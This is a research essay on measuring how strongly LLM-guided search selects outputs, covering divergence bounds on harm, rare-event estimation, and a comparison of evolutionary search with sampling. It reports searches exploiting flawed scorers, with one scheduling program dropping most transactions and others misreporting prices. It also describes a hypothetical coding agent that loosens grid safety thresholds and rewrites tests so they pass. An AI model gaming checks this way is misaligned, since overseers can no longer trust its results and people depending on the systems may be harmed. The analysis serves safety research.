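Matching the KL divergence rules out the search that always returns a harmful program, but it still allows a lot of harm. Suppose one base sample in a billion is harmful, and a procedure returns a harmful output 31% of the time and an ordinary base sample otherwise. Its KL divergence is about 5.9 nats, the same as that of best-of-1,000. The divergence is this low because it uses the logarithm of the probability ratio, so making a harmful output 300 million times more likely adds only 19.6 nats in the runs that return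 one.

Wachi and colleagues use a stricter measure, the chi-squared divergence, which is the average density ratio over the returned outputs minus 1. For best-of-n, that average is n²/(2n − 1), or about 500 for 1,000 samples. They prove a limit on harm that holds for any procedure and depends only on this average and the base rate.

The table gives the highest harm rate that each kind of match allows, if the base rate is one in a billion.

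| What the search has in common with best-of-1,000 | Highest possible harm rate |
|---|---|
| Score count of 1,000 | 100% |
| KL divergence of 5.9 nats | 31% |
| Average density ratio of 500 | 0.07% |
| Maximum density ratio of 1,000 | 0.0001% |

Only a limit on the maximum density ratio gives the same kind of guarantee as best-of-1,000. The ceilings derived earlier provide this limit for a tree search that draws every step from the base model. With two children per node and 20 levels, the limit is about a million, so a harmful output that the base model produces once in a billion samples is returned in at most one search run in a thousand. If a search gets only yes-or-no verdicts, each verdict can at most double the chance of harm, so the search needs about 30 verdicts before that same harm can become certain. Neither limit applies to an evolutionary search that changes the model's prompt.

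These are worst cases. If harmful outputs are no more common among correct answers than among wrong ones, a search that selects for correct steps does not tend to favor them. Its harm rate would stay near one in a billion, even with a score count of 10²⁰.

### When more selection makes the output worse

A flawed score often has a more ordinary effect, which is to rank mediocre outputs highest. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that as n grows, the average true quality of best-of-n's output either only rises, only falls, or changes direction exactly once. If it rises and then falls, the paper calls the turning point the hacking threshold.

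For example, suppose an output's true quality equals its score percentile up to the 99.9th, and every output above that exploits the scorer and is worthless. Best-of-n's average quality is then 0.90 with 10 samples, peaks at 0.94 with 31, and falls to 0.37 with 1,000. Drawing an exploit takes 1,000 samples on average, but average quality starts to fall after 31 because each extra sample then improves the good outputs by less than it adds in expected loss from picking an exploit.

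Limiting a search's equivalent count to this threshold of 31 would work fairly well in this example, because the exploits are the highest-scoring outputs, and a search can't return one without getting a score count of at least 1,000. But the proof by Khalaf and colleagues covers methods in which raising a single setting, such as n, steadily shifts probability toward higher-scoring outputs. A search with a larger budget may instead move to a different kind of output, with its own flaws, at nearly the same score.

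A reward model's training data also limits how much selection can improve true quality. In the model of Aouad and colleagues, the reward model learns from comparisons in which an annotator marks the better of two responses. If an average of c comparisons involve responses relevant to the prompt, no procedure can raise true quality by more than σ√(2 ln(1 + 2c)), whatever its KL divergence. With c = 300, this limit equals the one for a KL divergence of 6.4 nats, which best-of-n reaches at about 1,600 samples. A search with an equivalent sample count of 10²⁰ would have the same limit on its true quality, however high its score.

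Aouad and colleagues tested how true quality depends on the amount of data and the KL divergence. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true quality and trained smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. Their formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation, both for best-of-n and for a method that reweights outputs directly. They did not test sequential search.

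### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning at equal KL

In 2022, Gao and colleagues compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning, which uses feedback to change the model itself step by step so that it scores higher. They used GPT-3 models, with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model standing in for human judgment. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's comparisons, then used both methods to raise the scores these smaller models gave.

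Best-of-n and reinforcement learning both first raised the gold score and then lowered it, but reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence to do so. The gold score followed d(α − βd) for best-of-n and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are constants fitted for each method. Gao and colleagues found the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 samples and then checked it with 60,000.

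In the first formula, a small change in d can correspond to a large change in the sample count. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If the peak is at 4 nats, or about 150 samples, the gold score doesn't fall back to its starting value until 16 nats, or about 24 million samples.

Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence "should not be used" to compare the amount of optimization between methods. A model can change in ways that increase the divergence without raising either score. A tiny change in the right place can also greatly alter what a model does.

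Best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike at the same score from the smaller reward model than at the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between that score and the gold score at first, but it reached a higher peak gold score. This is some evidence that matching by score predicts average quality better than matching by KL divergence. It is weak evidence about sequential search, because Gao and colleagues left beam search for future work. The gold score is also an average, so it could stay high even if a rare kind of harm became a million times more common.

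### Does sequential search bring back extreme optimization?

Best-of-n can make a harmful output at most n times as likely, and this limit is useful partly because samples cost money. Nobody will draw 10²⁰ samples, so in practice best-of-n won't make a harmful output 10²⁰ times as likely. A sequential search can reach a result as rare as the best of 10²⁰ samples with a few hundred step-draws, even if each step is only a mild choice among ten options. One reader of Gillen's post called this a classic problem with quantilizers, since a plan made of individually likely actions may be very unlikely as a whole. If extreme selection on a flawed score is dangerous, the argument goes, then sequential search brings back a danger that the cost of sampling had prevented.

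*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a formal reason to expect extreme optimization to end badly. In its model, random or simple behavior is safe because most disasters take competence to bring about. In one example, a coding agent runs the software for a power grid and is rewarded for few outages and for passing simulation tests. A random agent would be unlikely to get its code accepted. A very capable agent could loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, which would reduce recorded outages, and rewrite the simulator so that the tests still pass.

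Developers can patch any flaw they know about, but Marklund and colleagues prove that ruling out every flaw can take a huge amount of information about what people want. Suppose a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome with a probability of only one in a million, because most outcomes are impossible in the world it is in. The reward would have to specify what to do in a vast number of possible situations. If the maximum quality is 1, the safety threshold is 0.5, and optimizing an unrelated goal yields a quality of about 0.001, their theorem implies that the reward needs about four million bits of this information.

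They also prove that limited optimization can help, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. Even a reward with very little information about people's preferences can improve on the best uninformed behavior if a KL penalty keeps the agent close enough to that behavior.

The theorem about catastrophe doesn't apply directly to a search with a large equivalent sample count. The theorem assumes that an agent knows its environment and finds the plan with the highest reward, and that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of dissimilar ones. A search for a better sorting program may be equivalent to 10²⁰ samples without affecting anything outside the program.

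Easy problems can also give huge counts. A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* compared subtraction with finding values that make a logical formula true, a problem with no known efficient method in general. A random guess at a 30-digit difference is right about once in 10³⁰ tries, and so is a random guess at the only solution to a formula with 100 true-or-false variables. A pocket calculator that does the subtraction therefore gets the same count, about 100 bits, as a program that can solve the formula. Pocket calculators aren't dangerous, so a large count is not enough to make a system dangerous.

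Armstrong made a related point in the post, that an AI is nothing to fear if its solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only a tiny bit better. A commenter gave the example of a problem in which every solution is worth between 0 and 1 and half of them are worth at least 0.99. A search that gains another 100 bits can then improve the result by at most 0.01. The count doesn't measure the size of such gains. In the comments on *A universal score for optimizers*, Alex Mennen compared two agents that get the same count: one picks 0.9 from options worth 0, 0.9 and 1, and the other picks 0.1 from options worth 0, 0.1 and 1.

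The limit Armstrong describes applies more to a search's benefit than to its risk. The 100 extra bits may add only 0.01 to the score, but they can still lead to an output that the base model would almost never write, and that output may have flaws the score doesn't measure. Such a small gain doesn't justify moving that far from the base model's usual outputs.

A stronger reply depends on how the harm comes about. Suppose each step can do harm by itself, such as by deleting a file, and earlier steps don't affect that chance. Keeping the top tenth of the options at each step multiplies the expected harm from each step by at most ten, so the total also grows at most tenfold, however many steps there are. The factor of 10²⁰ matters only if harm requires a combination of steps, like the nine options in the harmful program. Such combinations are easy to imagine in software, where several harmless-looking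 changes can together open a security hole.

Gillen proposes choosing the plan step by step while applying the limit to the plan as a whole. If each step instead had an equal limit, a search could discard only the worst 29% of options at each step to keep the density ratio of a 20-step plan below 1,000, which is far weaker selection than picking the best of ten. Gillen's method can select more strongly where the actions affect the harm independently, but a commenter doubted that real plans often split into independent parts.

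The danger also requires a scorer that favors the harmful outputs. Searches do find flaws in scorers, as two of AdaEvolve's forty runs did on the scheduling task, but an inflated benchmark score is far less serious than a catastrophe. A large equivalent sample count is a reason to check what the search selected for and how much damage an output could do, but neither can be determined from the count alone.

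Another of Gillen's readers worried that people would always be tempted to allow a little more optimization, because each increase seems to do little extra damage. With best-of-n, doubling the number of samples at most doubles the limit on harm. With a 20-step tree search, doubling the step-draws from 200 to 400 raises the limit on how much more likely the search can make an outcome more than a millionfold.

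## How can the count be estimated when it is too large to sample?

The direct way to estimate a search's equivalent count is to draw outputs from the base distribution and find the share of hits, meaning outputs that score at least as well as the search's result. That share estimates the tail probability p, and the waiting-time count is 1/p. Five hits in 10,000 draws give a count of 2,000, with a 95% interval from about 860 to 6,200. The relative error is roughly one over the square root of the number of hits, so getting it down to 10% takes about 100 hits. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that this means about 10¹¹ draws for a tail probability of one in a billion.

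If none of the m draws is a hit, the sample gives only a lower limit on the count. The chance that all m draws miss is (1 − p)ᵐ, which is 5% when p is about 3/m, so with 95% confidence p is below 3/m and the count is above m/3. For example, if none of 8,000 independent programs matches a search's result, the search is equivalent to more than about 2,700 samples, but the count could be 3,000, 10³⁰ or infinite.

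Levin suggested lower bounds of this kind for the C-score in *A universal score for optimizers*, but noted that random sampling would never match the result of any competent agent. Going beyond a lower bound requires either an assumption about the part of the distribution that no sample reached, or a way to sample from that part.

### Extrapolating the tail of the scores

One such assumption is that the highest scores follow a known curve. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, assume that the top part of the reward distribution is exactly Gaussian, with some mean μ and standard deviation σ, and allow the rest to have any shape. In their experiments the Gaussian part is the top fifth. The fit uses only the top tenth, to stay clear of irregularities at the boundary:

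1. Draw m outputs and keep the tenth with the highest scores.
2. Calculate the mean and variance of those scores.
3. Find the μ and σ of the Gaussian whose top tenth has the same mean and variance.

Li and colleagues use μ and σ to predict the average best score of N samples, and the same values also give p(s). If the top tenth of the scores has a mean of 5.51 and a standard deviation of 0.82, the matching Gaussian has μ = 2 and σ = 2. A search score of 16 is then 7 standard deviations above μ, which corresponds to about 8 × 10¹¹ samples.

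They prove that the error in the predicted best score is at most a constant times √(log N / m), plus a term that quickly vanishes as N grows. Because N appears only inside a logarithm, a small sample can be used to predict the best score of a much larger one. But a small error in the score can cause a large error in the count. If the Gaussian assumption is exactly right and m is 5,000, the estimate of σ is typically off by about 5%. The resulting count is then typically off by a factor of about two for a result 5 standard deviations above the mean, and by a factor of about 50 for a result 10 standard deviations above it.

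The larger risk is that the Gaussian assumption is wrong. Li and colleagues collected 5,000 rewards for each of two half-finished answers by a small Llama model to problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. A Gaussian fitted the top fifth of each set closely, with R² values of 0.996 and 0.999, and it also appeared to fit the rewards for nine more half-finished answers. However, 5,000 draws reach only about 3.5 standard deviations above the mean. As the 100-bit strings showed, a Gaussian can be accurate at 5 standard deviations and wrong by a factor of ten million at 10.

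Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, found a case where the tail contains a different kind of output. They scored 100-token continuations from a small model trained on children's stories by reading difficulty. The distribution of scores was strongly non-Gaussian. Many of the highest scores came from text that repeated itself, such as a name followed by the syllable "ru" dozens of times. The readability formula treats long words as difficult, so a very long word gets an extreme score. A curve fitted to ordinary stories would not account for this repetition, so it would make such scores look much rarer than they are, and the equivalent count would be too high.

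Li and colleagues also use the fit to guide a search. The search generates several 100-token openings, completes each several times, and predicts the best score each opening could reach. It then uses the rest of its budget on the most promising one. With a budget of 500 samples, this gave a total reward of 91.2 on AIME 2024, compared with 61.5 for choosing the opening with the best average reward. The search also beat best-of-n at every budget they tried, though the totals they report for AIME 2024 are inconsistent between paragraphs. The fit therefore seems informative at budgets of up to about 1,000, which is far below 10²⁰.

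They prove a lower limit on the search's equivalent count for a simplified case in which the quality of the openings and the variation among completions are both Gaussian. In that case, the search with a large enough budget N does at least as well as best-of-N^(1+γ). Their formula gives γ a maximum of 1/8, reached when the two sources of variation are equally large. At that maximum, a search with a budget of a million would be worth at least 5.6 million samples.

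### Extrapolating pass rates

Pass-or-fail tasks have no tail of scores to fit, so researchers extrapolate the success rate instead. Several studies have found that the negative logarithm of a benchmark's average success rate falls as a power of the number of attempts per problem. Extending this curve to a search's success rate would give an estimate of the equivalent sample count.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, show why the power law doesn't hold for a single problem. The chance that k attempts at the same problem all fail falls exponentially with k, which they confirmed on 128 mathematics problems. The power law appears only in the average across problems, and only if enough of them have very low success rates. For example, if success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after k attempts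 is 1/(k + 1). Solving 99.9% of the problems then takes 999 attempts at each, but a single problem with a 50% success rate needs only 10 attempts for a 99.9% chance of being solved.

Fitting a straight line on logarithmic axes is unreliable even for averages. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) give several reasons in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. The points on the curve come from the same samples, so their errors are correlated, and some points are much less certain than others. The power law may also begin only at a larger k than the sample covers.

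Kazdan and colleagues instead estimate how success rates vary across the benchmark. They assume the rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and choose the curve that makes the observed numbers of successes most likely. From that curve, they calculate the average success rate for any k. Using up to 100 samples per problem, they predicted results for up to 1,000 attempts and checked the predictions against results from 10,000 samples per problem. Their predictions were at least as good as those of earlier methods in every setting they tested.

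The fitted curve could give an equivalent count for a search's average success rate on a benchmark, within the tested range. It can't give one for a single problem that no sample has solved, because it estimates how many such problems have a success rate of one in a thousand or one in a million, but not which ones.

### Drawing from a better searcher

Levin proposed using rare-event sampling to measure an agent too good for random sampling to match. This method draws samples from a better optimizer than the agent, then corrects for the optimizer's bias toward good results. Statisticians call this importance sampling.

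For language models, the better searcher can be a second model that often produces outputs scoring s or more. The method weights each of these outputs by its probability under the base model divided by its probability under the second model, and counts outputs that score below s as zero. The average of these values over all draws is an unbiased estimate of p(s), as long as the second model can produce every qualifying output that the base model can.

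In the earlier task with 20 steps and ten options each, the base model gets every step right once in 10²⁰ attempts. Suppose a second model picks the right option 90% of the time. It gets all 20 steps right in 12% of its attempts, and each success has a weight of (0.1/0.9)²⁰, or 8.2 × 10⁻²⁰. Multiplying this weight by 12% gives the base model's success probability, 10⁻²⁰. A thousand draws from the second model would include about 120 successes and estimate that probability with an error of about 9%.

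Levin thought this fitted the intuition that the measurer must be "at least about as smart as the agent". The measurer does have to find results at least as good as the agent's. It must also find them in all the ways the base model could, whereas the agent needs only one. Levin also suggested measuring how much an agent improves with Monte Carlo tree search and inferring its C-score from that, but he had no explanation of why this would work.

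The second model's probabilities must also be known. For a language model, the probability of a whole output is easy to calculate from the probabilities of its tokens. But a tree or evolutionary search can reach the same output through too many different histories to add up their probabilities, so the search under study usually cannot serve as the better searcher.

Even when both probabilities are known, the weights can become unstable because each is a product of one ratio per token. Suppose the logarithm of each ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, which means the ratio itself varies by about 10%. Over 300 tokens, the variances add up to 3, and 1,000 weighted draws are only as informative as about 50 equally weighted ones. If the standard deviation is 0.3, the variances add up to 27, and it takes about 5 × 10¹¹ weighted draws to match one equally weighted draw, because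 almost the entire average comes from a few extremely large weights that a normal run would never include.

The observed weights may not show that answers are missing. Suppose 1,000 different answers are equally good and equally likely under the base model, but the second model nearly always writes the same one. All the successes in a run then have the same weight, so the estimate looks very precise but is 1,000 times too low. This makes the equivalent count 1,000 times too high, and the search looks better than it is. Yang and colleagues warn that the effective sample size, the usual check on the weights, cannot detect answers that never turned up.

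The method makes the second model by adjusting the base model's weights. Training rewards the model for moving toward the rare event and penalizes it for departing from the base model's token probabilities, which discourages it from relying on a few easy ways to reach the event. The reward has to be a smooth function of the model's probabilities, so a test suite or a running time would need a smooth substitute.

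Most of the events they tested were the appearance of a particular token within a short text. They could calculate reliable reference values for these events because the model already computes, at every position, the probability that the token comes next. Adding these probabilities along an ordinary output until the token appears, or until the text ends if it never does, gives an unbiased estimate of the chance that the token appears at all.

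For token events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, with training included. With GPT-2 Small and 128 draws per estimate, 95% of estimates for events rarer than 10⁻⁷ were typically within a factor of 16 of the true value. That is precise enough to distinguish a search equivalent to a million samples from one equivalent to a billion.

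### Splitting one rare event into many common ones

Multilevel splitting uses only the base model. It starts with N independent outputs, called particles, and repeatedly replaces the lowest-scoring one with a new draw from the base distribution that must score higher than the particle it replaces. The particles' scores therefore rise steadily. Nested sampling, a method from Bayesian statistics, uses the same procedure.

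Each removal cuts off about 1/N of the probability remaining above the previous threshold. If all the particles have reached s after K removals, the estimate of p(s) is (1 − 1/N)ᴷ, or about e^(−K/N).

If every replacement is a fresh, independent draw and no scores tie, K has a Poisson distribution with mean N ln(1/p), so the error can be calculated. For p = 10⁻²⁰, ln(1/p) is about 46, so 100 particles need about 4,600 replacements. The standard deviation of K is √4,600, or about 68. Dividing by N gives an error of about 0.7 in ln p, so the estimated count is typically within a factor of two of the true value. Direct sampling would need about 2 × 10²⁰ draws for the same accuracy.

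| Tail probability | Replacements with 100 particles | Error in ln p | Typical error in the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 1,380 | 0.37 | factor of 1.4 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 2,300 | 0.48 | factor of 1.6 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 4,600 | 0.68 | factor of 2.0 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 23,000 | 1.5 | factor of 4.6 |

Another version removes many particles at once. At each stage, the algorithm sets a threshold, discards the particles below it, and refills the population from the survivors. Multiplying the survival fractions gives p(s). If half the particles survive each stage, every stage adds one bit of selection, and reaching a p(s) of 10⁻²⁰ takes about 66 stages. *Interpretable Causal Discovery via Causal-Effect Constraints* (2026) applies this method to a problem outside language modeling and cites a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris for it.

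Splitting is a sequential search, because earlier scores decide which outputs survive. Unlike beam or evolutionary search, it also provides an estimate of its own equivalent count. After K replacements with N particles, matching the lowest-scoring survivor would take about e^(K/N) best-of-n samples. The same run gives a count for every score it passed, so a team can use it to convert the results of several other searches on the same task.

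With a pass-or-fail score there are no intermediate thresholds, so splitting does no better than direct sampling.

### Getting fresh draws above a threshold

The calculation assumes one can draw from the base distribution restricted to scores above a threshold. Drawing whole outputs until one qualifies is impractical, since each replacement would take about 10²⁰ attempts near the end of the example. Instead, one can copy a surviving particle and change it at random, repeatedly, until it has little in common with the original. This is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which samples from a distribution through a long series of small random changes.

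For language models, one suitable change is to cut the output at a random token and have the base model rewrite everything after the cut. If all outputs have the same length, the rule is to keep the new version if it scores above the threshold and otherwise keep the old one. Repeating this enough times gives a draw from the right distribution. If each replacement takes 50 rewrites, the example needs about 230,000 rewrites instead of 4,600 draws.

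Early mistakes can become almost permanent. Suppose the score in the 20-step task is the number of right steps, and the threshold has reached 18. A particle with a wrong first step can correct it only by rewriting all 20 steps, and the chance that the new version still has 18 right is about 1 in 6 × 10¹⁵. The chain therefore effectively changes only the last few steps, and soon most of the particles have openings inherited from a few ancestors. If 100 particles are only as informative as 10 independent ones, the error in ln p rises from 0.7 to 2.1, and the count is typically off by a factor of eight.

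The run can also miss the best approach. Suppose one base sample in 1,000 uses an approach that reaches s once in 1,000 tries, and no other approach reaches s, so the true count is a million. With 100 particles, there is only about a 10% chance that any of them starts with this approach. If the rewrites never change a particle's approach, about nine runs in ten get stuck below s, which makes the count look enormous or infinite. In most of the remaining runs, one particle in 100 has the approach instead of one in 1,000, so the estimated count is ten times too low.

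Dorman and colleagues used cutting and rewriting in their study of children's stories, but with a gradual preference for extreme scores instead of thresholds, and then reweighted the results. They discarded the first 10% of each chain and all samples from any setting where the chains had not converged to similar results. Using about as many tokens as 4.2 million direct samples, they estimated probabilities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could reach. But some estimates far out in the tail still changed substantially when they doubled the chain length. Yang and colleagues tried this approach on events with known probabilities and got no hits for those rarer than about one in 100,000. They attribute this to the local changes, which make it hard to reach isolated groups of qualifying outputs.

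*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) bases its estimator on multilevel splitting, but describes the method for particles that are lists of numbers. The method changes these particles in small steps guided by gradients, and such steps can't be applied directly to the discrete tokens of a sampled answer.

An ordinary evolutionary search also changes surviving outputs and keeps the better ones, but multiplying its survival fractions doesn't give p(s). Gideoni and Gal (2026), in *Distribution Matching Evolutionary Algorithms for Rare Event Sampling*, show that simple forms of evolutionary search approximate MCMC, but for a distribution in which each output's probability is proportional to a power of its reward, however likely the base model is to write it. The argument also requires that turning program A into program B be as likely as turning B into A. A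 model that tries to improve programs will not usually meet this condition.

### Splitting unfinished outputs

Splitting can avoid restricted draws by working on outputs while the model is still writing them. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) starts with N unfinished outputs, each with a weight of 1/N. Every few tokens, the method sorts them into groups by how promising they look. It then copies outputs in small groups and drops outputs in large ones until the groups are about the same size, and divides each group's total weight equally among its members. At the end, it adds up the weights of the outputs that score at least s.

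Suppose 10 of 1,000 unfinished outputs look promising, with a combined weight of 0.01. The method might expand them to 500 copies, each with a weight of 0.00002, and reduce the other 990 to 500. If five of the promising copies reach s and nothing else does, the estimate of p is 0.0001.

Every token comes from the base model, and Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased regardless of how the method forms the groups. Poor grouping makes the estimate less precise. They tested this with a small story-writing model and a prompt for which a classifier rates about 1 in 80,000 continuations as toxic. Each run used 14,336 samples, so direct sampling would find no toxic story in about 84% of runs. The method with random groups found none in 91% of runs.

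Grouping by the classifier's score for the unfinished text was 0.38 times as efficient as direct sampling, since the opening of a story may be a poor predictor of its ending. The best settings began by grouping outputs with similar internal activations and switched to the classifier's score later. They were about twice as efficient as direct sampling, but their estimates still varied between runs by more than the probability being estimated.

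Samples from the weighted method remain useful if the threshold changes. In another test, Liu and colleagues set up each method for a high toxicity threshold and reused its samples for a lower one. Two methods that draw from a modified distribution, similar to importance sampling, underestimated the probability at the lower threshold by about 60%, because they had concentrated their samples on outputs above the original threshold. The weighted method was off by 1% to 14%, depending on the grouping. A team comparing two searches with different scores could therefore use one set of weighted samples for both.

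A gain of two at a probability of 1 in 80,000 is small compared with the theoretical gain from splitting at 10⁻²⁰. Direct sampling can't check an estimate as small as 10⁻²⁰, and the token events with reliable reference values had probabilities only as low as about 10⁻⁹. A team can compare its estimates with direct sampling at lower thresholds, where both methods get hits. If the results disagree, the larger count is not trustworthy, but agreement doesn't rule out a kind of output that appears only at higher scores.

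## What have direct comparisons of search with independent sampling found?

The largest direct comparison of search with independent sampling is the October 2026 study by Oved and colleagues, which drew the pools of 8,000 independent programs mentioned earlier. It covers three evolutionary strategies (OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve) on five tasks. Each strategy ran 40 times on each task, for 600 runs in all. Each run had 200 iterations, so each strategy made 8,000 proposals per task. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini wrote the programs in the main comparison.

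Two of the tasks, circle packing and the Heilbronn problem, are mathematical. The Heilbronn problem is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. The other three tasks come from computer systems. Cloudcast involves planning large data transfers, transaction scheduling involves ordering database transactions so they finish quickly, and PRISM involves scheduling the work of servers that run language models.

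### What a proposal costs

One proposal used as many tokens as 5.7 samples on average. A sample took between 4,100 and 6,000 tokens, depending on the task. A proposal took an average of 23,000 with OpenEvolve, 27,000 with EvoX and 34,000 with AdaEvolve. The gap widens during a run because the program to improve and the archive both grow. Some strategies also make extra calls to ask the model how to steer the search.

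Counting proposals also distorts comparisons between strategies. On one task, one strategy used 1.9 times as many tokens per proposal as another, so with equal numbers of proposals it had nearly twice the token budget. Counting model calls corrected for only about an eighth as much of this difference as counting tokens did.

Tokens are also an imperfect unit. Proposals use so many tokens mainly because their prompts are long, and providers usually charge less for prompt tokens than for tokens the model writes. A proposal may therefore cost less than 5.7 times as much as a sample in dollars.

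### Scores at equal tokens

Oved and colleagues compared evolutionary search with independent sampling at equal token budgets. They split the budget among k runs of an evolutionary strategy, took the best result, and used whichever k gave the highest average score. For independent sampling, they drew as many samples as the same budget allowed. They then divided the evolutionary score by the sampling score.

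With gpt-5-mini, evolution led by 5% or less on 11 of the 15 pairings and by 23% to 28% on three others, all on the Heilbronn problem. Sampling was slightly ahead on the remaining pairing, Cloudcast with OpenEvolve, but the 95% interval for that ratio, 0.97 to 1.12, includes 1.

| Task | gpt-5-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn | 1.23–1.28 | 1.17–1.26 | not tested |
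| Circle packing | 1.01–1.04 | 1.01–1.07 | not tested |
| Cloudcast | 0.99–1.05 | not tested | 1.53–1.59 |
| Transaction scheduling | 1.02–1.04 | not tested | 1.15–1.25 |
| PRISM | 1.00 | not tested | 1.06–1.15 |

Each range covers the three strategies, and a ratio above 1 means that evolution scored higher.

Measuring the budget in tokens instead of proposals gave sampling about six times as many attempts but lowered the average ratio only from 1.09 to 1.07. The extra attempts added little because sampling's best score had nearly stopped rising on most tasks.

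The results with Claude Haiku 4.5 on the two mathematical tasks are similar to those with gpt-5-mini, and Oved and colleagues took this as evidence that the task decides whether search is worthwhile. They acknowledge, however, that the size of search's lead depends on the model as well as the task. On the three systems tasks, the nine ratios for Gemini 2.5 Flash average 1.30, compared with 1.02 for gpt-5-mini on the same pairings. Cloudcast changed the most, from near parity with gpt-5-mini to a lead of more than 50% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

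The comparison also stops when the pool of samples runs out, at 28 to 48 million tokens, so it uses only about a fifth of the evolutionary runs. Evolution was still improving at that point, while sampling had mostly leveled off. Oved and colleagues therefore say that the window favors sampling and that the leads they report for evolution are lower bounds. But they chose the number of runs k after seeing the results, which favors evolution. A team starting a new search wouldn't know the best k in advance.

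### A fivefold lead that came from an exploit

AdaEvolve initially scored 5.06 times as high as sampling on transaction scheduling, by far the largest lead in the study. Oved and colleagues then checked the winning programs and found that AdaEvolve's best one had scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions.

The task has three workloads of 100 transactions each, and a schedule that finishes sooner scores higher. In their September paper on seeds and iterations, Oved and colleagues explain that the scorer checks whether a schedule validly orders the transactions it contains, but not whether it contains all of them. AdaEvolve's program kept one transaction from each workload and dropped the other 99. The omission was less obvious in OpenEvolve's best program, which completed two workloads and dropped about 45 transactions from the third.

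For the October paper, Oved and colleagues reran the best programs from both methods and credited only those that scheduled every transaction. AdaEvolve's ratio fell from 5.06 to 1.02, and OpenEvolve's fell from 1.14 to 1.02. EvoX's ratio stayed at 1.04 because the best programs from all forty of its runs had scheduled every transaction. Counting tokens instead of proposals would not have exposed the problem, because AdaEvolve found the exploit early and with few tokens, so its ratio was 5.06 by either measure.

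Only 3 of the 120 scheduling runs ended with a winning program that failed the check, but a team that keeps the best of forty runs will pick an exploit if even one run finds it. The search can also spread an exploit once it appears. In the worst run, the 69 best distinct programs all used the exploit.

Cloudcast had a similar flaw. Its scorer calculated a transfer's cost from price data supplied by the program being scored, so a program could make its plan look cheaper by misreporting prices. Correcting for this reduced EvoX's ratio from 1.08 to 1.05. On PRISM, the top program in 22 of 120 runs answered only 2% of requests, but a separate check excluded these programs from the comparison. The scorers for the two mathematical tasks check the output themselves, and the audit found no exploits there.

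### More runs or longer runs?

A team running a search can divide a fixed number of proposals into many short runs or a few long ones, a choice that best-of-n doesn't involve. Oved and colleagues calculated the average best score for every combination of up to 40 runs and 200 iterations, and found that the best split varied widely. With about 800 proposals on PRISM, EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 iterations, while OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22.

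Long runs were sometimes wasteful. EvoX had 8,000 proposals available on PRISM but reached its best score with 32 runs of 60 iterations. AdaEvolve's score on transaction scheduling stopped improving after 40 iterations, but the September paper used the original scorer, so the plateau probably reflects how soon AdaEvolve found the exploit.

On the Heilbronn problem, as on Cloudcast, the ranking of the strategies changed with the number of runs. AdaEvolve had the highest average for a single run, at 0.0304 against 0.0296 for EvoX. With the best of forty runs, EvoX was slightly ahead, at 0.0352 against 0.0350.

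EvoX's best score across forty runs is 19% higher than its average score for a single run. Part of the full search's strength therefore comes from best-of-40 sampling, where each sample is a whole search.

### What the leads are worth in samples

Oved and colleagues don't convert their ratios into sample counts, but their October paper includes another figure that allows a rough extrapolation. They report how much the last doubling of the number of samples raised sampling's best score, which was 3.63% on Cloudcast. If every further doubling added the same percentage, closing a 5% gap would take log 1.05 / log 1.0363, or about 1.4 doublings, which would require a pool 2.6 times as large as the existing one.

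The table shows the result of this calculation for the strategy with the largest lead on each task, using gpt-5-mini. The calculation is much cruder than the tail-estimation methods described earlier.

| Task | Evolution / sampling | Gain from the last doubling | Further doublings needed | Multiple of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1.00 | 0.38% | at most 1.3 | at most 2.5 |
| Cloudcast | 1.05 | 3.63% | 1.4 | 2.6 |
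| Transaction scheduling | 1.04 | 0.44% | 8.9 | about 490 |
| Heilbronn | 1.28 | 1.37% | 18.1 | about 290,000 |
| Circle packing | 1.04 | 0.00% | no limit | no finite answer |

Both methods used the same number of tokens, so the last column also shows how many sampling tokens are needed to match one search token. The ratio is about 2.6 on Cloudcast and about 290,000 on the Heilbronn problem, where sampling would need roughly 2.3 billion samples, or more than 9 trillion tokens, to match search.

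Search has almost the same lead over sampling on Cloudcast and circle packing, but the equivalent sample counts are very different. Sampling was still improving on Cloudcast, so a modestly larger pool could close the gap. On circle packing, the last doubling of the pool produced a gain of 0.00%. Even if the true gain were 0.005%, the largest value that could round to 0.00%, sampling would need about 780 more doublings to catch up, or roughly 10²³⁶ times the pool.

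A lead of a few percent can therefore correspond to almost any number of samples. Oved and colleagues correctly conclude that evolution wins by 5% or less in score on most pairings, but the winning programs may still be far rarer than anything in the pool. Whether finding such rare programs is worth the extra effort depends on the task. A 4% improvement to a server schedule may not justify a complicated search, but mathematicians trying to break a record often compete over much smaller differences.

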